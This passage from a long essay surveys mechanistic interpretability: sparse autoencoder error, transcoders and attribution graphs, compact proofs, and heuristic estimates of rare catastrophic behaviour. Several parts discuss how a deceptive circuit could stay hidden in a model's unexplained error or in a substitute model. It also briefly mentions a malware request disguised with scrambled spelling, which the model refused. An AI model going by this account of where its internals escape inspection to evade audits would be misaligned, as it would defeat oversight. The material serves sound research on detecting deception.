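Defenders of mechanistic accounts can reply that an account doesn't need to hold everywhere. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great. This doesn't refute the rule, because engineers state the rule with its limit. Similarly, "recommend when praise outnumbers complaint" may be a good account of how the restaurant network treats short reviews that quote nobody.

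This is a fair reply if researchers state the domain in advance and others can check whether an input belongs to it. Anyone can check whether a review contains a quotation, but a domain described as "reviews like the 200 we tested" is much less useful, because nobody knows which similarities matter. Rai and colleagues would define a circuit's domain as all the inputs that the model processes in the same way, but they admit that describing those inputs is a separate problem.

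A domain can also be too narrow to be useful. For example, an account of what a model does when it isn't deceiving anyone could be accurate and still give no reason to think the model won't deceive people in other cases.

When an explanation states which inputs it covers, researchers can test it both on those inputs and on others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for single weights in networks with very few connections. Each explanation states the inputs on which a weight matters. Removing the weight should make the model worse on those inputs and leave it unchanged on all others, so the explanation can fail by including too many inputs or too few. The paper reports that many weights in these networks have such explanations, but that this isn't true of ordinary networks. It also acknowledges that knowing when a weight matters is not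 the same as fully understanding it.

### Accounts that predict failures

Researchers who have found a network's real mechanism should be able to predict which unfamiliar inputs will change its behaviour, just as an engineer who understands the metal in a spring can calculate roughly when the spring will fail.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used their sparse model's circuit for closing lists to predict how the model would behave on very long nested lists. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so they expected the model to use too few closing brackets on these lists, and it did.

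The same mechanism should also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the model uses two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, so the model correctly closes it with one bracket. If a comment before the list adds four tokens, two of them unmatched open brackets, the average rises to 3/14, or about 0.21, and the model should wrongly close the list with two. The model made this mistake when tested with unmatched brackets in a comment. Tests on the long lists also confirmed that the failures followed the strength of the averaged signal inside the model.

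Even in these models, an account of a component may not hold on every input. Across all kinds of training data, some components of the string-closing circuit responded only to the property the account named, but others didn't.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line will end in fixed-width text, the model counts the characters in the current line. Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers used this knowledge to design a kind of optical illusion for the model.

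They examined what else these heads do and found that, in files listing changes to code, the heads sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that putting "@@" in ordinary text would draw attention away from the line break and interfere with the count. Inserting it into a passage where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79 disrupted the prediction.

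To check whether any meaningless string would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same passage. After most of them, a line break was still the most likely next token. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mostly from computer code, and the pairs that distracted the heads more also tended to have a larger effect on the prediction. This is good evidence that the heads matter for the count. But the researchers would not have arrived at "@@" from the account of counting alone. They used the account to choose which heads to examine, then found the string by observing those heads on a wider range of text.

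Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known mechanisms can predict which of a model's answers will be wrong. They gave Llama 3 8B five tasks and changed the inputs in ten ways, such as adding typos or rephrasing the prompt.

In name completion, the model must determine whether the right name came first or second. The researchers located the activations that carry this information and copied them from a new prompt into several prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed to match the position from the new prompt, they concluded that the mechanism was working and that the model's answer to the new prompt was probably right.

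Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the names came from another language, their method scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best method based on the model's own confidence. Their method did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input. It did less well when researchers knew little about the mechanism. On unchanged questions from MMLU, a collection of exams on many subjects, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions have little in common except that they are multiple choice.

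This method is good for catching mistakes, but it can't predict which inputs will cause them, because it requires the model's activations and answer for each new prompt. By contrast, researchers can use the account of bracket counting to write a prompt that will fail.

The evidence so far comes mostly from favourable cases. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Such predictions also depend on parts that researchers have already found. Researchers could predict the bracket errors because the averaging that causes them is part of the circuit. Many of GPT-2 small's wrong names depend on heads that carry information about the object, so nobody could have predicted them from a circuit that left those heads out.

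## Substitute models and their unexplained error

A single neuron may respond to unrelated things, which can make an account based on neurons unclear. Some researchers therefore train a substitute model, which imitates part of a network using parts that are easier to understand. The substitute never matches the network exactly, but researchers can calculate the difference on any given input. This difference directly measures something the account leaves out.

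### Activations as sums of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation vector x from a language model and tries to rebuild it from a few features. It has a dictionary of directions d1, d2, …, usually many more than x has dimensions. For each input, it gives every feature a strength f1, f2, …, and nearly all of these are zero. The activation is then

x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + error,

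where b is a constant vector. This equation always holds, because the error is simply whatever the features miss.

Training has to balance a small error against a small number of active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard version that minimises

|error|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …),

where λ is the price of using features. Suppose x is (3, 0.4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An exact reconstruction has strengths of 3 and 0.4, so at λ = 1 it costs 3.4. The cheapest choice is f1 = 2.5 and f2 = 0, which costs 2.91. The autoencoder drops the weak feature and understates the strong one, leaving an error of (0.5, 0.4).

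Gao and colleagues avoid the understatement by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, the autoencoder in the example gives the first feature its full strength of 3, and the error is only (0, 0.4).

A low error with few active features doesn't guarantee a useful account. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate feature for every activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature but would only list the activations, with no structure to learn from.

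### What the error costs

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the real activations. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure common in earlier work, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2, zeroing a layer raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase, so it scores 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The comparison with training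 compute is more informative, because developers use a great deal of compute to reduce the loss by small amounts.

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. A formula with a constant term fit the error of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders much better than one without. In their formula for GPT-4 with 128 active features, the error levels off at about 18% of the variation in the activations, however large the dictionary is. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that some of what the autoencoder misses isn't rare features it has yet to learn. Gao and colleagues mention unstructured noise as one extreme possibility.

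### Whether the error is noise

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that putting reconstructions into GPT-2 small changed its predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same size did. If the error were harmless noise, the reconstructions should have done no more damage than the random changes.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result but proposed a fairer comparison. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the size of the reconstruction error. These changes usually affected the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. The match was close at the layer they studied most but varied considerably across layers.

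So the errors aren't unusually destructive, but they aren't necessarily harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features present in only one of them. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture could well contain information the model uses.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error contains by testing how well a single matrix could predict it from the original activation. They used autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The matrix typically predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variation explained in most cases.

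A missing feature would produce this kind of predictable error. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction d and strength f, the error contains f·d. A matrix can extract the strength along d and output f·d, as long as d is roughly at right angles to the other features' directions. The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, which we would expect if larger dictionaries learned features that smaller ones had missed.

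The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

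One possible cause of the error was that the autoencoder had the right features but combined them poorly. Engels and colleagues tested this by searching for a better combination for each activation, using the same dictionary and number of active features. This reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network helped more, but predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

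Including the matrix in an account would add the predictable part of the error and make the account more faithful. But the account would be no easier to understand, because the matrix would have millions of entries and nobody would know what they meant.

Training autoencoders on a narrower range of text seems to reduce mainly the linearly predictable part of their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma model. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and a matrix could predict a smaller share of it. They may have used their limited number of features on medical concepts that the general-purpose ones had no room for.

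Autoencoders can also miss how features fit together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built artificial activations by adding up features in realistic combinations, but these lacked the plateaus found around real activations. Adding up plausible features therefore does not necessarily produce a realistic activation.

Even a small error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. After 20 passes through the data, reconstruction error had stopped improving, but features from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. After over 1,000 passes, the average similarity between matching features rose to 0.73, where 1 means identical.

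### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again using a few active features. Each feature reads from the input along one direction, r, and writes to the output along another, d. The dot product of one feature's d and a later feature's r measures how strongly the first drives the second through the residual stream. If the dot product is 0.5 and the first feature has an activation of 4, the first feature adds 2 to the second feature's input.

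*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the output of their own MLP layer and every later one. Models often repeat the same feature over several layers, which makes circuits long. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer.

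Researchers at Anthropic trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

With the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so the share on ordinary text would probably be higher. One reason the predictions differ is that an error in an early layer changes the input to later layers, where the transcoder makes further errors.

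To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a version of the substitute model whose output always matches the original model's. They recorded the original model's attention shares and normalisation divisors on that prompt and held them fixed, much as Golden did. They then added the transcoder's error back to its output at each layer and token. If an MLP layer writes 5 along some direction and the transcoder's features supply 3.8, an error node supplies the remaining 1.2. If the features supplied nothing, the error node would supply all 5 and the final output would still match, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

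The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each node adds to later ones. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. Apart from constants, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows, so a reader can trace it back step by step. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace them back any further.

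The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from a feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature in turn gets 70% from the input tokens and 30% from another error node. Each step is 70% explained, so the completeness score is 0.7. But only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the influence on the output traces back to the tokens, so the replacement score is 0.49. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

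The full graphs are too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers therefore remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence, which makes the account less complete. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Error nodes show how much of a graph is unexplained and where, which is more than a circuit's faithfulness score shows. But they don't show what the model was computing there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder reconstructs scrambled text poorly because such text is so unlike typical prompts.

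In a companion paper on Haiku, the Anthropic researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those cases the graphs explain only part of the computation.

### Omissions that no error node marks

An attribution graph holds the attention shares fixed, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. This omission does not add to any error node. For example, if a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because some heads attend to the token that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model more likely to predict "Sally" again.

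The problem is worse when the model's answer depends mostly on attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to pick the year in which the Second World War ended from three options, labelled A to C. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature that was active near the correct option, but nothing showed how the model determined that this option was correct. They found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

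Extending the graphs to attention is difficult because a head's score depends on two tokens at once. Every feature on one token can combine with every feature on the other, so 100 active features on each give 10,000 pairs for a single head. Several heads may also carry out one computation together, so studying them one at a time could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggested training substitutes for the attention layers as well, which might produce fewer and clearer interactions.

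The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the important fact may be that the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph of active features won't show this. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which only works if someone already suspects what is missing.

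People can also misread a transcoder's features even when its reconstruction is perfect. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features by looking at examples of text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found this by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a feature for refusing harmful requests can't be tested on every possible request.

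### Whether the substitute works the same way

Barez and colleagues warn that even if researchers find no circuit that produces deception in a substitute model, the original may still have one, because the two models may reach the same outputs by different routes. The substitute may also contain features and circuits that the original lacks. They call this the proxy fidelity problem. A search that covers every feature in the substitute can therefore support only the claim that the substitute has no such circuit. Part of any such circuit in the original could lie in the substitute's unexplained error.

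Anthropic's transcoders have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer as well as the final answer, which should make a completely different method less likely. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this requirement isn't enough. It describes a small network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

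- neuron 1 = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- neuron 4 = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- answer = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 + neuron 3 + neuron 4 − 1)

The first four neurons form one layer, and the answer neuron forms the next. If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons equal 1 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. According to an online account of the experiment, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate results and the answer. A graph of this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, whereas in the network it depends on the intermediate results.

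Training encourages this shortcut because the sparsity penalty rises less when an already active feature writes to another layer than when a second feature becomes active. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. Two features that each write a vector of length 1, in different layers, incur two penalties, while a single feature that writes both vectors incurs at most about 1.4 times the penalty for one.

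Some evidence suggests that the same shortcut occurs in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in the graphs from ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

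Researchers can look for such differences by changing something inside both the substitute and the original and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the version of their substitute that matches the original exactly on a given prompt. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries didn't fix this and may have made it slightly worse, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

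The results for individual connections were more encouraging. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. In the case studies, changing a feature usually had the expected effect. However, the researchers often changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest, so these tests support only a rough version of the account.

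Barez and colleagues propose a more systematic check, the interchange intervention. Researchers run the original model on one input, replace an internal value with the value it takes on a second input, and make the corresponding replacement in the substitute. If both use the same mechanism, their outputs should change in the same way. Researchers could also train substitutes to pass this test.

The test would detect the lookup table in the four-input network. Suppose both pairs differ, so the answer is 1, and we replace the first layer's output with its value from an input where neither pair differs. This sets all four neurons to 0, so the real network's answer changes to 0. The transcoder's answer stays at 1, because its features have already written that answer without using the first layer's output. In a large model, though, researchers can try only a small fraction of the possible replacements,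 and they first have to decide which parts of the two models correspond.

Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much a substitute's computation can differ from the original's, given how well the substitute reconstructs the original. The four-input network shows that ordinary reconstruction error alone can't provide such a limit. The transcoder's error is zero on every input the network can receive, yet it skips a step the real network needs. A useful limit would also have to account for how the two respond when someone changes their activations.

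## Bounding what is left out, by proof or by assuming it is noise

Researchers have proved limits on what an account leaves out, but only for very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns accounts of a tiny transformer into proofs that it gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. The proofs assume the worst about everything the accounts don't explain, so they hold however the unexplained parts behave.

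Gross and colleagues use "pessimal ablation", which replaces the omitted parts with whichever values would do the most damage, rather than with zeros, averages or resampled values.

In the restaurant network, suppose an account gives the exact formulas for neurons 1 and 2, but for neuron 3 gives only a range of 0 to 1 for what it adds to the output. This range is correct if no review has more than five exclamation marks. When the first two neurons give −1.1, the output can't be higher than −0.1, so the account guarantees a negative verdict. When they give −0.2, the output could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so the account doesn't guarantee either verdict. In a proof, we then have to count the review as a miss even if the network gets it right. If the account guarantees the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 reviews, the network's accuracy on them is at least 90%.

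A bound like this may be far below the network's real accuracy, but it can't be above it. It also depends on the limit of five exclamation marks, because without it the account couldn't guarantee any negative verdicts.

### The length of a proof

Each of these proofs combines a mathematical argument with a computation. The argument shows that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with the given architecture. The computation runs that program on one network's weights, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is a good measure of the proof's length.

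Proving that a network's accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but usually takes far too long. A compact proof takes less computation than running every input and establishes a lower bound above zero. A mechanistic account helps by showing which computations the proof can skip, and the gap between the bound and the true accuracy shows how much precision is lost by skipping them.

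### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained a transformer to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It had one attention head, no MLP layer and 32-dimensional vectors. Four numbers was the longest input for which the researchers could feasibly check every possible sequence, about 16.8 million (64⁴) in total. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

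The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which gives it about 3.4 times as much attention after the softmax. For the sequence 10, 12, 11, 5, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6%, and the 5 gets almost none. The copying step therefore mostly promotes 12.

This short account describes the attention scores very well. In the matrix of scores for every pair of numbers, the strongest component has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next has about 13. The strongest component hardly depends on the query number and rises steadily with the number being attended to.

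The account leaves out how the scores depend on a number's position in the sequence. When Gross and colleagues set that part of the scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by this ablation test the omission does not reduce accuracy.

A proof can't drop the same term, because the term might change the answer on some sequences. The term's typical size is 0.31. If position raises the score of the smaller of two neighbouring numbers by 0.31 and lowers the score of the larger by the same amount, the larger number's lead falls from 1.24 to 0.62, and it gets only 1.9 times as much attention as its neighbour. The proof has to show that the model still answers correctly in such cases, or count them as misses.

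### What the shorter proofs guarantee

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table gives the average guarantee across the 151 models for some of them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
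| Sub-cubic, both simplified | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path with the crudest error bound | 0.000003 | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. It needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them alone. To cover the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the proof checks simpler ones such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. The proof is called cubic because doubling the range of numbers multiplies the operations it needs by eight, compared with 32 for brute force.

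Even the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the models get nearly all of them right.

The sub-cubic proofs save more work by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately. This can make the bound much looser when two parts depend on the same variable. Suppose one part contributes 100y and another contributes −100y, where y is either 0 or 1. The total is always 0. But the lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −100, so adding them guarantees only that the total is at least −100. The bound allows for y being 0 in one part and 1 in the other, which can never happen.

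Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70% to 35%.

The simplified versions keep only the strongest channels of some matrices and bound the error from dropping the rest. One of these matrices belongs to the direct path, which carries information from the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. Simplifying these parts doesn't yet shorten the whole proof, because the researchers found no way to bound the copying step that takes little computation and still had to multiply out its matrices in full.

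The proof in the bottom row guarantees the right answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. It concerns the same models as the other rows and simplifies the same path as the proof that guarantees 63%. The two proofs differ only in how they bound the error, so a very poor guarantee doesn't show that an account is wrong.

However, more faithful accounts tend to give tighter bounds. The strongest channel of the attention scores was more dominant in some of the 151 models than in others, so the account "attend to larger numbers" was more faithful to those models. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for them. For one group of proofs, the channel's dominance explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account.

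A proof also needs an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for deciding whether a paragraph is deceptive.

### Errors without known structure

The guarantees get loose because small errors pass through several steps, and the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues traced this through the attention scores of one model, which come from a product of four matrices. Two turn numbers into vectors, and the other two, the query and key matrices, prepare the vectors for comparison.

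After the researchers removed the strongest channels from all four matrices, what remained looked like random noise. The product of these leftovers changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the error never puts a smaller number ahead of a larger one.

To find the figure of 1.85, though, they had to multiply the matrices out, which is the work a compact proof tries to avoid. Their cheaper methods gave much higher limits:

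- Multiplying together the largest singular value of each leftover matrix gives a limit of 43. An error of that size could hide a difference of six between two numbers.
- Using only the overall size of each matrix's entries gives a limit of 2,732. This is useless, because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.
- Their best shortcut, which tracks how much each row can vary, gives a limit of 5.67. It is still three times the true value, but low enough to be useful.

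Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". They can see that the errors don't build up by doing the full multiplication, but they have no other explanation, and they speculate that in many cases no short one exists. If so, Cilliers was partly right, because people could find out that the omitted parts of a network are harmless only by doing a calculation about as long as the one they hoped to skip.

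### Proofs for other networks

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to a few other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and others worked on modular addition, and Wilson Wu and others studied networks that learn group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list into one. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and others found that a more detailed account gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

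In all these cases, someone had to write the proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct one automatically. It starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error,

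where K is the most that the layer can stretch any difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, so the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. To keep the proof short, the method considers only the strongest feature at each neuron and computes ReLU(3) = 3. The error is 2, the size of the ignored input. The proof uses that size as its bound on the error, which can be much too high. If the strongest feature contributes −3 and the other contributes 2, the output is 0 with or without the weaker feature, but the bound is still 2.

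The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave a useful guarantee within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model, where the total error was too large.

The size of the ignored inputs also measures how strongly features interact. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total input to a typical neuron, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Raising it to 92% increased reconstruction error by about 25%.

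They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer and deleted the rest. An ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of its usual performance, while one trained with a mild penalty retained 63%. This makes it more plausible that an account could ignore interactions, but it is far from a guarantee. The researchers consider the measure of interactions, not the proof, their main contribution.

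### Treating the remainder as noise

Proofs give poor guarantees partly because they allow for coincidences that almost never happen. Suppose an account omits 10,000 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.001. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10 in size. If the signs are random and independent, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, because the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The chance that it exceeds 1 is less than one in 10²¹.

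If the model's preferred answer leads by 1, a proof can't guarantee that the omitted terms leave the answer unchanged, but if we assume that the terms' signs are independent, we can be practically certain that they do. Gross and colleagues suggest this kind of change, from worst-case guarantees to typical-case estimates, as a possible way forward.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the reasoning behind such estimates. If we know the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, our best guess for the average of their product is

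E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E stands for the average. We revise the guess if we find a reason to think that they are related.

Mathematicians often reason this way about problems they can't solve. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one number in 100 starts a twin pair, so we'd expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved.

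Christiano and colleagues then apply the same argument to pairs of primes that differ by one. It again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the only one is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

The estimate can therefore be wrong for two reasons. We might find four pairs instead of one by bad luck, and the method lets us calculate how likely that is. We might also overlook that every second number is even, and the probability of 1 doesn't account for such a mistake in the argument. The same is true of a calculated chance of one in 10²¹ for the omitted terms of a network. That figure is correct if the signs are independent, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to be independent.

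Christiano and colleagues hope for a general procedure, a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical question and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof, an estimator always gives an answer, and further arguments may change it. They list six properties an estimator should have, such as not changing its estimate in response to an irrelevant argument, but they know of no estimator that has all six. They also expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. For example, if two effects of +100 and −100 cancel, accounting for only one of them gives a larger error than accounting for neither.

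*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This is a useful test for substitute models. Engels and colleagues could typically predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error from the original activation, so treating all of that error as noise ignores a part that could be corrected.

### Estimates for random networks

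Christiano and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center, which is trying to use this approach to estimate how often an AI model will do something catastrophic. Testing the model on random inputs doesn't work well if catastrophes are very rare. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate chances takes about three million samples, but observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

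But if a single cause makes all three things go wrong together, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

The organisation's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input.

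The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. This is easy for one neuron. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.4. For several neurons, the method also has to track how their values are related. If one neuron computes ReLU(z) and another computes ReLU(−z), they are never active together, so the average of their product is 0, but the presumption of independence gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Tracking the correlation between their inputs corrects this error. The method can also track relationships among three or more neurons, but this takes more computation.

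The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its method were more accurate than sampling with the same number of operations, across a very wide range of operation counts. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many operations. They did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for a million samples, the method can sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, while sampling will probably never encounter such an event.

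These estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate for an individual network, because the mathematical result bounds only the average error across many networks with random weights. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used ReLUs. The advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks, and on real hardware the method was often slower than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised it.

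### Whether a trained network's errors are independent

Networks with random weights are the best possible case for the presumption of independence, because their weights are drawn independently. Training changes the weights together, in response to the same errors, and may leave them related in ways that are hard to detect.

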